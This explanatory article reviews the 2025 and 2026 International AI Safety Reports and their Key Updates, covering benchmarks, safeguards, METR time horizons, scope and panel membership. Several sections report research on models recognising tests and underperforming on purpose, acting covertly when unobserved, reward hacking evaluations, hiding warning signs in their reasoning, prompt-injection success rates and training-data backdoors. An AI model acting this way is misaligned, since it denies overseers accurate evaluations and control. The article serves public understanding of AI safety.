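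He cautioned that there was no public information about how o3 handled open-ended work, and nothing to confirm or rule out major new dangers. But progress over the next year supported his broader point about speed. In 2024 an AI system had reached silver-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2025 leading systems reached gold, as the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced with the next edition.

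### First reactions

Early coverage concentrated on how fast AI was advancing. Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents pursuing a goal* (2025) opened with AI agents and quoted the Chair's note at length. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2025) treated the report as a counterpart to the IPCC's work and planned three weeks of articles on its roughly 300 pages.

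TechRepublic's *U.K.'s International AI Safety Report Highlights Rapid AI Progress* left out some of the report's caution. The article quoted the finding that AI could write instructions for making pathogens and toxins that surpassed experts' plans, but it ended the quotation just before the qualification that the practical value for novices "remains uncertain". It also presented AI's ability to "aid research on pathogens" as help with making biological weapons, though the report described research that could serve good or bad ends.

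In *A summary of what's in the 2025 International AI Safety Report*, a set of seminar slides from Victoria University of Wellington, Knott criticized the Paris summit rather than the report's science. He wrote that the report was supposed to inform discussion at the summit, but "As we saw, that didn't happen!"

In the most developed criticism of the findings, Dobbe argued that the report looked for safety mainly inside the models. The report had partly addressed this problem. It acknowledged system safety, criticized existing tests for "glossing over" how people use AI, and said that scientists could not manage the risks alone. But most of the methods it examined in detail were technical, so Dobbe was right about its emphasis.

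## Why were two updates published in late 2025, and what did they add?

Bengio's team introduced Key Updates because AI could change significantly within months, or even weeks. The late note on o3 had already shown how quickly a yearly report could go out of date. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl write in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that reasoning models such as o3 were "a recent development with uncertain implications" in January 2025. By October, millions of people used them every day.

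Each update is about a tenth as long as the 2025 report. The first is about 32 pages and the second about 28, and roughly a third of each is references. The first covers AI's capabilities and five areas of risk: biological weapons, cyberattacks, AI companions, jobs, and human control of AI. The second covers safeguards and risk management. Neither has a section on bias, privacy, copyright or the environment, which all had chapters in the January report.

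Clare and Prunkl led both updates while preparing the 2026 report. Eighteen people wrote the first and 13 wrote the second. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) mentions more than 100 experts, but that figure is for the Report as a whole. The Expert Advisory Panel gave technical feedback on both updates. Full editions also name the companies and civil society groups that reviewed them, whereas the updates thank only individuals for comments, five in the first and three in the second. However, the Australian government lists four Australian organisations that contributed to the first update, including the Gradient Institute and Good Ancestors Policy.

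### How reasoning models improved

Developers had previously improved their models mainly by training larger ones on more data. The first Key Update, which the UK government published, attributes many of the past year's biggest gains to two other methods.

One method is a newer use of reinforcement learning after the main training run. The model attempts problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and coding, and receives a reward for correct answers. It learns to write out intermediate steps before answering. The other method, which Bengio had noted in o3's results, is to use more computing power on each answer, which lets a model write longer chains of steps or compare several solutions. Large training runs still mattered, and the four largest models up to that time all came out in 2025.

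The table combines scores from the update with those that Bengio and colleagues gave for FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond.

| Measure | What it tests | Earlier result | Result by autumn 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Over 2,500 expert-written questions in more than 100 fields | Under 5% (models from early 2024) | About 26% |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics problems that take experts hours or days | About 10% (start of 2025) | About 25% |
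| GPQA Diamond | PhD-level multiple-choice science questions | About 75% (December 2024) | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Real software engineering problems | About 40% (late 2024) | Over 60% |
| Time horizon | Length of software and reasoning tasks, in human working time, that AI completes half the time | 18 minutes (a year earlier) | Over 2 hours |

Some of these scores probably overstated the models' abilities. One analysis found that models could reproduce up to 35% of the text of SWE-bench Verified problems word for word, compared with 18% for similar tests, which suggests that they had seen the problems during training. The exams also contained errors. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam were probably wrong.

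AI agents also did much worse in simulated workplaces. The best completed 30% of 175 tasks in a simulated software firm and fewer than 40% of tasks in a customer service simulation. The evidence on real programmers was mixed. In large trials at several companies, developers with AI tools completed 26% more tasks. In a smaller trial, 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI, perhaps because they already knew the code well.

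In January, experts had disagreed about how fast AI would progress, and in particular whether larger training runs would give it the abilities it lacked. The update changed that debate because AI had since gained some of these abilities without much larger runs. Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI was more likely to keep improving than to reach a plateau, though the update itself does not include this forecast. They also saw consequences for governance. For example, a rule that applies only to models trained with at least a certain amount of computing power could miss a smaller model that becomes very capable by using more computing power to answer each question.

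### Precautions against biological weapons

In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind added safeguards to new models without proof that the models were dangerous. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, which includes tighter security against theft of the model and restrictions on weapons-related use. OpenAI used similar protections for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. Google DeepMind added safeguards to Gemini 2.5 Deep Think because it judged that the model's technical knowledge was already an early warning sign.

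Some independent evidence gave reason for concern. In one study, language models outperformed 94% of the experts tested at troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. But many of the studies in this area had not been peer reviewed or independently replicated, and researchers still disagreed about whether AI would give realistic attackers much help. For the three companies' decisions, the update cites only the companies' own documents, which are good evidence of what the companies decided but much weaker evidence of how dangerous the models were.

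The first Key Update showed that leading developers now considered uncertainty about how much AI helps novices a sufficient reason for precautions. The update did not settle that question from the January report.

The other risk sections contained smaller changes. In a US government competition, one AI system found 77% and fixed 61% of the software flaws created for the test across 54 million lines of code. AI systems still could not reliably carry out a complete cyberattack without human guidance, and it was unclear whether attackers or defenders would gain more. AI had little visible effect on total employment or wages, though one study suggested employment was falling among young workers in jobs that use AI heavily. AI companions, which had no chapter in the January report, now had a section because some services reported tens of millions of active users. Studies linked AI companions to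 both reduced loneliness and emotional dependence.

### Could a model tell that it was being tested?

The first Key Update added early evidence on a worry from January's report, that an AI system might behave well only when people were watching. In a few laboratory studies, models recognised that they were being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness, and gave answers that could mislead the testers, for example by doing worse than they could.

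The writers also cited research that looks for this awareness inside a model. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) studied Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, whose internal workings are open to researchers. Asking a model whether it is being tested can reveal that it is, so they used a "probe", a simple mathematical tool for detecting a concept in a model's internal activity.

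To build their main probe, the researchers gave the model pairs of nearly identical texts. Both texts in a pair included a question about whether the model knew it was being evaluated, but the answer was "yes" in one and "no" in the other. They recorded the model's activity for both answers and calculated the average difference, which gave them a direction in the space of possible activity. They could then measure how far the activity from any new prompt pointed in that direction.

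The probe scored 0.816 at telling test prompts from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A rule based only on prompt length scored 0.584. The researchers then applied the probe to four sets of prompts that other researchers had used to study deception. In the four sets, it classified 37%, 81%, 94% and 100% of the prompts as tests. If this information also affected the model's responses, its behaviour on such tests might be a poor guide to its behaviour in real use.

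In a further experiment, Nguyen and colleagues instructed the model to do badly on 1,000 questions about hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Altering its internal activity along directions found by their probes recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Adding a line to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%, raising accuracy to about 51%. The researchers suspected that the model was not using the representation they had found to decide when to underperform.

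The probe may also have detected something simpler than awareness, such as a prompt's format. The prompts it classified as tests tended to be more formally structured, and it misclassified some real users' mathematics questions as tests. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) raises this objection to probe studies in general. Other researchers have found similar signals in more models. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, examined 15 models and found that the signal grew predictably with model size. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), a study of six models, reports that a probe built from simple pairs also worked on unfamiliar tests, but warns against reducing evaluation awareness to a single measure.

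Better evidence that awareness of being tested affects behaviour comes from experiments described in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk from Apollo Research, which tests AI for deception. A model acted covertly more often when researchers removed its reasoning about being tested, and less often when they inserted such reasoning from another transcript. This suggests that the model behaved better partly because it thought it was being tested.

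The first Key Update was more cautious. It noted that most of the evidence came from theory and laboratory experiments, and cited research that found models were not yet capable enough at such behaviour to cause harm in real use. In February 2026, Bengio included early signs of deception and situational awareness among concerns that were "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. That slightly overstates the change, since the January 2025 report had already described o1's basic scheming capabilities. But that report's statement that there was little evidence of models behaving differently under observation was out of date.

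### How well did safeguards work?

The second Key Update, also published by the UK government, examined what developers were doing about these risks. Developers commonly train models to refuse harmful requests by having people rate their answers and rewarding the kinds of answer that get good ratings. To deal with the mistaken ratings described in the 2025 report, researchers worked on ways to detect misleading patterns and gave raters better tools for finding errors.

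Developers also use adversarial training, in which they attack their own model and train it to resist. This had helped somewhat, and the success rate of "prompt injection" attacks, which use specially designed inputs to get around safeguards, had fallen slightly for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. But an attacker with ten attempts still succeeded about half the time. A model that resists most single attacks can therefore still be easy to break. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a rate of only about 7% per attempt would produce this result.

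The figure comes from results that AI developers reported for one type of attack, but the update's list of highlights presents it as how often sophisticated attackers bypass "safeguards" in general. The figure does not measure how often someone could obtain, for example, useful help with a biological weapon.

The new results quantified one part of January's finding that attackers could usually get past safeguards, but didn't change the conclusion. Other studies suggested that attacks were requiring fewer resources relative to defences. In one, a few hundred malicious documents in a model's training data were enough to make it misbehave in response to particular prompts, whatever the model's size.

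Developers were also combining several imperfect safeguards, an approach called defence-in-depth that the 2025 report had found most promising. They might remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse harmful requests, use a separate program to block harmful answers, and monitor how people use the product. If three safeguards each missed a fifth of attacks and failed independently, fewer than 1% of attacks would get past all three. But a skilled attacker can design an attack to defeat each safeguard in turn, and researchers had shown that this could work.

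One layer could even weaken another. Developers can look for warning signs in the steps a model writes before its answer, but if they use those steps to correct the model in training, it may learn to hide the signs and still misbehave.

Safeguards were weakest for open models, which by then were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. Developers had tried to make open models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, but others could often reverse this with a little more training. Filtering that knowledge out of the original training data seemed to work better, though it is difficult to find all of it.

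Watermarking had a similar problem. A watermark is a hidden pattern in AI-generated content, such as slight changes to an image's pixels or a preference for certain words in a text. Some methods for tracing images had become more reliable, even after compression or some editing, but people could still remove or forge many watermarks with fairly simple changes. Watermarks remained useful for tracing ordinary AI-generated content, but less so against someone determined to hide its origin.

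### More safety frameworks, with uncertain effects

At least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks by November 2025, more than twice as many as at the start of the year. These were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. None of these is Chinese. In China, Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI have produced a framework, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) cites its second version, from July 2026.

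A typical framework sets out tests for dangerous capabilities, thresholds at which the company will add protections, and measures to prevent model theft. If the risk is too high, the company may restrict access or pause development. Most frameworks focus on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and AI systems that act autonomously.

The increase was the clearest change in risk management since January, but it showed only that more companies had made plans. The second Key Update gives several reasons to doubt how much the plans reduce risk:

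- Many of the measures are voluntary. A study of earlier commitments to the White House found that companies had kept them inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking and worst on securing their models against theft.
- Companies lack clear methods for deciding how much risk is acceptable. Many frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do without explaining how much real-world harm would follow.
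- Outsiders often cannot check the results. The OECD studied 20 organisations that reported on their AI risk management and found that few disclosed their full methods or systematically checked whether their controls worked in practice.

The updates also noted significant disagreement about whether current safeguards were appropriate or sufficient. This left in place the January report's broader judgement that developers could not reliably quantify the risks.

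### What a short update can and cannot do

The updates let Bengio's team report important developments before the next full edition was ready. Governments could read about the new biological safeguards in October 2025 instead of waiting until February 2026. A short report on a few subjects is also easier for a busy official to use than a volume of several hundred pages.

But the updates saved only a modest amount of time. The first came more than eight months after the 2025 report and less than four months before the 2026 report, and the second came only ten weeks before the 2026 report. Much of their material then went into the new edition, including the findings on layered safeguards and company frameworks, as DFKI's *2026 international ai safety report published* describes. An update in early summer would have shortened the wait for new findings, but it would have come too early to include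 GPT-5 and some of the other main evidence.

The first update also had less room to explain disagreements. The January report had set out at length why experts disagreed about subjects such as loss of control, but the update covered human control of AI in about a page. It focused on subjects with significant new evidence, which is sensible for an update but could make readers think the omitted risks had become less important. Including jobs, where total effects had barely changed, partly avoided this problem.

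It is harder to tell whether faster publication weakened the review, because the comments on drafts are not public. At least one error got through, since the second update's reference for China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 leads to a California law.

No third Key Update appears to have been published. The Australian government still counted two when it updated its page on 1 June 2026, and *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a review published in November, cites the February 2026 report. By early December, ten months had passed since that report, longer than the gap that led Bengio's team to publish the first update.

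## What did the 2026 edition conclude, and how has it held up?

The 2026 report's main conclusions were that general-purpose AI was improving quickly but unevenly, that evidence of real harm was growing for several risks, and that safeguards were getting better but still had serious limits. Within ten months, its account of what AI could do in software and mathematics was out of date. Its warning that test results are a poor guide to real use has held up well. There is still too little public evidence to say whether its judgements were right on loss of control or on whether AI will speed up its own development.

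### Which risks the 2026 report left out

The 2025 report had 13 chapters on particular risks and one on open models. The 2026 report has eight risk chapters and discusses open models under risk management.

| Class of risk | In both reports | Only in 2025 | Only in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious use | Fake content; manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical weapons | None | None |
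| Malfunctions | Reliability; loss of control | Bias | None |
| Systemic risks | Labour markets | The global divide in AI research and development; market concentration and single points of failure; the environment; privacy; copyright | Human autonomy |

Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they no longer address issues "such as" bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. They do not mention the other two chapters they dropped, on the research divide and market concentration.

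Bengio gives two reasons for narrowing the report. First, the risks at the frontier are highly uncertain, so careful analysis is especially valuable there. Second, a narrower report leaves the broader effects of AI to the UN's scientific panel. The introduction connects the first reason to the evidence dilemma, which is most acute for the risks scientists know least about.

The change can be read as a return to the narrow commission from Bletchley Park, after the 2025 report had strayed from it. The Bletchley Declaration gives weaker support for this reading because, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, it also recognised AI's effects on human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy.

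The stated rule also doesn't explain every choice. The 2026 edition kept fake images and cloned voices, although the risk they pose is neither limited to frontier AI nor especially uncertain. Criminals can make them with free or cheap tools that need no technical skill, and the introduction lists AI-generated media among the risks with robust evidence. The edition also kept job losses but dropped market concentration, even though the future of both depends on how capable AI becomes. The team must also have considered how important each risk was.

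The other reading is that the Report dropped what many governments care about most, including present harms such as bias, which participants had raised at Bletchley. Some of this material survives in the chapter on capabilities. In one study, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of those about Ethiopia. In some countries more than half of the population uses AI, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But the Report now uses these figures to describe the technology's limits and spread, and no chapter assesses the resulting inequality as a risk.

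Both readings are right. The narrower scope is closer to what the Report was commissioned to cover, but it makes the Report less useful to governments with other priorities. The UN's panel did not publish its preliminary report until July 2026, five months after the 2026 edition dropped the chapters. The Report's own assessment of privacy and copyright is still available only in the 2025 edition.

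### What the writers found about the remaining risks

By the 2026 edition, the evidence on AI in cyberattacks included real attacks as well as laboratory tests. Security analyses by the companies whose models the attackers used indicated that criminals and state-associated groups were using general-purpose AI in their operations. The analyses describe AI as a tool for human attackers, not a replacement for them. The executive summary also repeats the US government competition result, but describes the 77% as a share of the flaws "present in real software". The organisers had created those flaws for the test, so the wording makes the result sound closer to ordinary hacking than it was. Bengio and colleagues still could not say whether attackers or defenders would gain more from AI.

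Like the 2025 report, the International AI Safety Report 2026 judged that AI systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control. But the tests had become harder to trust, because models more often distinguished tests from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations, for instance by getting a passing score without doing the task. A developer could therefore release a model without noticing a dangerous capability.

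The 2026 edition adds a section on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make informed choices and act on them. Early studies suggest that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage "automation bias", a tendency to accept a system's output without enough scrutiny. A small share of AI companion users showed signs of growing loneliness and less contact with others. The findings on automation bias begin to fill the gap in research on passive loss of control that the 2025 report noted, though they concern individuals rather than whole institutions.

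Open models have clear benefits for researchers and for organisations with less money. But a developer cannot recall one after release, and users can run it where nobody is monitoring. Keeping a model closed does not fully contain its abilities either, because other developers can train weaker models on its outputs, a technique called distillation. Some researchers have produced highly capable models this way from as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can spread the leading developers' advances to others, but it cannot advance the frontier by itself because it needs a stronger model to copy.

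The last section of the 2026 report covers how society could absorb the damage when some safeguards fail, since no safeguard is complete. Its suggestions include stronger critical infrastructure, tools for detecting AI-generated content, and institutions that can respond to unfamiliar threats.

### Scenarios and forecasts for 2030

In 2025 the experts said only that progress might be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. For the 2026 report, the OECD turned this range into four scenarios.

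| Scenario | AI in 2030 | How it would come about | Historical comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Progress stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Training gains run out, or investment or computing power falls short | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off around 1960 |
| Progress slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some errors, but learns new skills poorly | Existing methods keep improving without overcoming their main weaknesses | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
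| Progress continues | An expert collaborator that completes many professional tasks that take people a month | Computing power and data keep growing, and new algorithms help | Moore's law, the steady doubling of computing power on chips |
| Progress accelerates | Matches or surpasses people in cognitive work, but mostly lags behind them in physical work | Major breakthroughs, with AI contributing more and more to its own development | DNA sequencing between 2000 and 2020 |

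The OECD considered all four scenarios plausible, and the 2026 report does not assign them probabilities. That is honest, given how little the experts agreed, but it means that almost no outcome could prove the exercise wrong. A minister planning for 2030 can learn the range of plausible outcomes from the report, but not which of them are more likely.

The forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts about future events, are easier to check. The experts gave even odds that models would answer 55% of undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2027 and 75% by 2030. In their median scenario, AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030. They expected self-driving vehicles to still be in limited use then because of regulation, infrastructure and cultural resistance.

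In a separate pilot study, AI forecasting experts gave a median probability of 20% that AI would soon progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Superforecasters, who are generalists with good forecasting records, put the probability at 8%, or at 18% if AI came to outperform human researchers on month-long projects.

Most of these expectations assume that developers will keep adding computing power. The amount used to train the largest models had grown about fivefold a year. The 2026 report gives inconsistent figures for growth by 2030, with 125-fold in the chapter summary and roughly 3,000-fold in the text. At fivefold a year, the first would take three years and the second five.

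### How long a software task can AI complete?

One forecast in the 2026 report is specific enough to compare with events. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some software tasks that take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than 10 minutes a year earlier. They projected that if the trend continued, by 2027 agents would complete tasks that take several hours, and by 2030 tasks that take several days.

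The figures come from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the evaluators pay skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks and average the times of those who succeed. They then run an AI agent six times on each task and fit a curve to the results. In simplified form, the curve is

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

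where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon at a 50% success rate, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A time horizon is thus a measure of difficulty. It does not tell anyone how long the agent works, and agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate required. The half hour in the 2026 report is the horizon at 80%, so "reliable" here means failing one in five tasks of that length. At 50%, the horizon was just over two hours, about five times as long. The report also puts success below 25% on four-hour tasks, which is a steeper fall than the method implies, since a curve through the report's other two points gives about 40%.

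METR's more recent headline results are for 50%, so the fair comparison is with the two hours and not with the half hour.

| Date | Longest 50% time horizon | Tasks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 | About 2 hours 17 minutes (GPT-5) | METR's original set |
| January 2026 | About 5 hours (Claude Opus 4.5) | METR's original set |
| Early 2026 | About 12 hours (Claude Opus 4.6) | Revised set, with more long tasks |
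| November 2026 | Up to 27 hours | New, harder tasks with checkable answers |

The last figure is from *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. The 2026 report had used a doubling time of seven months, based on the previous six years. Over a year, the horizon grows by a factor of a little over three at the slower rate and ten at the faster one. Starting from GPT-5's result, the slower trend would have produced a horizon of about 10 hours by November 2026.

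The four results in the table are not strictly comparable, because METR changed the tasks. METR (2026) published a revised set on 29 January, five days before the 2026 report came out. It raised the number of tasks that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which was still few. None took longer than 30 hours, and METR warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable. The best models were close to the limit of what the test could measure. Cotra (2026) pointed out in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

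The estimates also depend on the choice of curve. In March, METR (2026) reported that other reasonable curves would cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. A 35% cut would reduce 27 hours to about 17.5 hours, still well above 10.

Errors in the human times could have a larger effect. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But it would move old and new results together, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. For now, the pace of improvement is more certain than any single horizon. The analysis did not test whether METR hired stronger professionals for the harder tasks, which might change the doubling time as well.

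In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results from 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Beyond that, difficulty rose steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The advance that the 2026 report highlighted, from under 10 minutes to half an hour, falls within the easier range, so the gains made since then were harder to achieve.

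The forecast for 2030 was for an 80% success rate. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, a 50% horizon of 27 hours corresponds to an 80% horizon of roughly five hours. This is an estimate, not a METR measurement. It would mean that agents had reached tasks of "several hours" by the end of 2026, slightly ahead of the 2026 report's date. Even if progress then slowed to the old pace of doubling every seven months, agents would manage tasks of three working days in early 2028, about two years early.

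So the forecast was right about the direction but too slow about the pace. This is partly excusable, because the report considered only evidence published before December 2025, and experts who knew the data well made similar errors. In mid-January 2026, Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, which already allowed for some acceleration. By March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called her software forecasts much too conservative. METR's November figure was close to her original estimate, although the tasks had changed by then.

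### Longer tasks, but not always better work

The 2026 report lists "independently executing multi-day projects" among the things most experts agreed AI could not do. A 27-hour horizon is more than three working days, so this limit no longer holds for well-specified software tasks at a 50% success rate.

Most projects are less tidy than METR's tasks, which are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. The people whose completion times METR used as the human baseline had no special knowledge of the work, and METR compares them to new employees or freelance contractors. An agent that can do eight hours of such work may not be able to do eight hours of an experienced employee's work, which depends on past conversations and familiarity with the code and often has no automatic test.

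Kinniment and colleagues added some tasks that require more judgement. On coding and optimisation, models usually matched or beat the skilled people tested, and they were improving on tasks that are hard to score. But when METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, one of the Report's writers, welcomed these more creative tests and was not surprised by the results.

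The research organisation Epoch AI has tested AI on its own employees' work. In February, Anson Ho, who helped write the 2026 report, first tried to automate his job there, and the AI failed every task. Epoch AI then assembled a larger set of its regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded AI by the standards it applies to staff. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then tested six models, including newer versions of both, and found that none met the standard for an employee.

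Two-thirds of the marks is a lot for a system that can work at any hour on any subject. How much it saves an employer depends on how long someone needs to find and fix the mistakes that lost the other third.

Naam (2026) makes a stronger claim in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, comparing benchmark horizons with data that OpenAI and Google have published about AI use inside their own companies. By his calculation, the leading models' 80% horizon on METR's scale was 26.7 hours at the start of September, which is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for real work (about 12 minutes) and 177 times Google's (about 9 minutes).

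Naam's ratios probably exaggerate the gap. He reconstructed the 26.7 hours from Epoch AI's index of general capabilities, not from a METR measurement, and the figure is about five times the estimate that follows from METR's November result. There is also some dispute about whether the companies' data include impossible tasks, which would make AI look worse. Even with five hours instead of 26.7, however, the benchmark horizon is about 25 times OpenAI's figure. An 80% horizon of 12 minutes on real work is also shorter than the half hour that Bengio and colleagues reported from benchmarks a year earlier.

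The 2026 report called this difference between tests and practical use the "evaluation gap", and it is the report's best-supported conclusion. The gap may even have widened, because scores on checkable tasks rose so quickly. Reinforcement learning drove many of those gains, but it is harder to apply to choices such as which research direction to pursue.

### Mathematics, cyberattacks and safety tests

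The report's assessment of mathematics was out of date within the year. Bengio and colleagues wrote that most experts agreed AI could not solve problems requiring "novel insights or heavy compositional reasoning" (combining many steps or ideas). By the end of 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in the field. The forecast that AI would score 75% on undergraduate-level FrontierMath problems by 2030 looks very cautious by comparison.

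This was part of a wider acceleration. Epoch AI fitted several growth curves to four measures of AI capability and tested how well each curve predicted results not used to fit it. Three of the measures, including an index of mathematics tests and METR's 50% time horizon, showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models.

The finding that AI was getting better at cyberattacks has also held up. METR's task set includes cybersecurity tasks, so they contributed to its rising time horizons. But these tasks are exercises with fixed answers, so they don't include a defender who notices the attack and responds. They also don't show how quickly companies will repair flaws that AI finds for them. It is still unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more, which is the question that matters most to governments.

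Safety testing became harder in 2026, much as Bengio and colleagues had warned. METR's evaluators now search every set of results for "reward hacks", in which an agent gets credit without doing the task properly. They use language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, which several people then check. In January, they changed or removed some tasks that were easy to cheat on. A full evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and METR has not published time horizons for some major models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

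Tests can also be too easy. When a model completes nearly every task, evaluators can tell that it is good but not how good, which is why the interval for Opus 4.6 was so wide. A company that had promised extra protections above a certain level of capability could not have told from such a result whether its model had passed that level. New tasks solve the problem for a while. If the longest were four times the best model's current horizon, the horizon would catch up in about seven months at the current pace.

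These difficulties do not prove that a company has released a model with a dangerous ability its testers missed. Longer time horizons are evidence that AI systems can work autonomously, which is one capability relevant to loss of control. But a system would also need to evade the people overseeing it, and METR's software tasks do not measure that, so longer time horizons do not show whether the judgement about loss of control is right.

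### Is AI speeding up its own development?

The difference between the OECD's third and fourth scenarios depends largely on whether AI can accelerate AI research. The 2026 report's evidence on this was mixed. AI agents beat people at research engineering tasks when both had two hours but did worse when both had eight. Bengio and colleagues also noted that the public knew especially little about the systems AI companies used internally, where any acceleration would probably appear first.

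METR's staff, who were able to look inside Anthropic, assessed it in October 2026 and concluded that AI might be making the company's AI progress about twice as fast, according to Newsroom America. Six years of advances in two, as in the pilot forecast, would mean progress three times as fast. The comparison is loose because the forecast was about the whole field and METR looked at one developer.

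Outsiders can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk and describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

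Naam calls the redactions irresponsible for a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress. Anthropic has a plausible reason for them, since publishing a method for faster AI research could bring about the acceleration that worries people. But the redactions leave governments with a credible evaluator's conclusion and without most of the evidence behind it. The 2026 report had identified this lack of evidence as a gap in the science, but by December it was partly due to nondisclosure.

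The first of the OECD's four scenarios already looks wrong, because progress did not stall after 2025. The second is still possible if the recent gains in software and mathematics fail to spread to less clearly defined work. Choosing between the third and the fourth would require knowing what happens inside the leading companies, and the Report has no power to make them disclose it.

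## Which governments still back the report?

Of the 30 countries that backed the 2025 report, only the United States did not back the 2026 report. A government backs an edition by nominating someone to the Expert Advisory Panel and letting its name appear in the published text.

### The panel, name by name

In the 2025 report, Bengio named 33 nominees, from 30 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN. The 2026 report names only the countries and organisations, and refers readers to a website for the nominees' names. But when Bengio and colleagues posted the report to a research archive on 24 February 2026, they included the 32 nominees among its authors.

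Twenty-five people are on both lists. They are the nominees of the EU, the UN and 23 countries: Brazil, Canada, Chile, China, Germany, India, Indonesia, Israel, Italy, Japan, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Türkiye, Ukraine and the UK. The table shows the other eight seats.

| Seat | January 2025 | July 2025 | February 2026 |
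| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Australia | Bronwyn Fox | Awaiting nomination | Liming Zhu |
| France | Guillaume Avrin | Guillaume Avrin | New nominee |
| Ireland | Ciarán Seoighe | Ciarán Seoighe | New nominee |
| Kenya | Nusu Mwamanzi | Mary Kerema | Mary Kerema |
| OECD | Jerry Sheehan | Audrey Plonk | Audrey Plonk |
| Philippines | Dominic Vincent Ligot | Awaiting nomination | New nominee |
| United Arab Emirates | Marwan Alserkal | Noora AlMalek | Noora AlMalek |
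| United States | Saif M. Khan | Abby Warren | None |

The author list doesn't show who nominated whom. Three names on it are unfamiliar (Leandro Angelo Aguirre, Jonathan Collas and Aoife McLysaght), and three countries have no known nominee (France, Ireland and the Philippines), so these three people presumably fill those seats. Ireland replaced Seoighe, the only nominee to have published a dissent. Nothing suggests the dissent was the reason, and he was still on the panel 14 months after publishing it.

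The middle column comes from the UK government's list of 4 July 2025. Australia and the Philippines had empty seats then and filled them by February 2026. The United States had a nominee in July, so its absence from the 2026 report is not just a seat that was never filled.

Khan and Warren both worked for the Department of Commerce. Warren is its Deputy General Counsel for AI and Technology and oversees legal and policy issues, according to the US Department of Commerce's *Abby Warren*. Khan's name was still in the report published nine days after Donald Trump's inauguration, so the new administration probably chose Warren and at first meant to keep the seat. The list does not prove that she took an active part, and it contains at least one error, giving South Korea's nominee the job title of Nigeria's.

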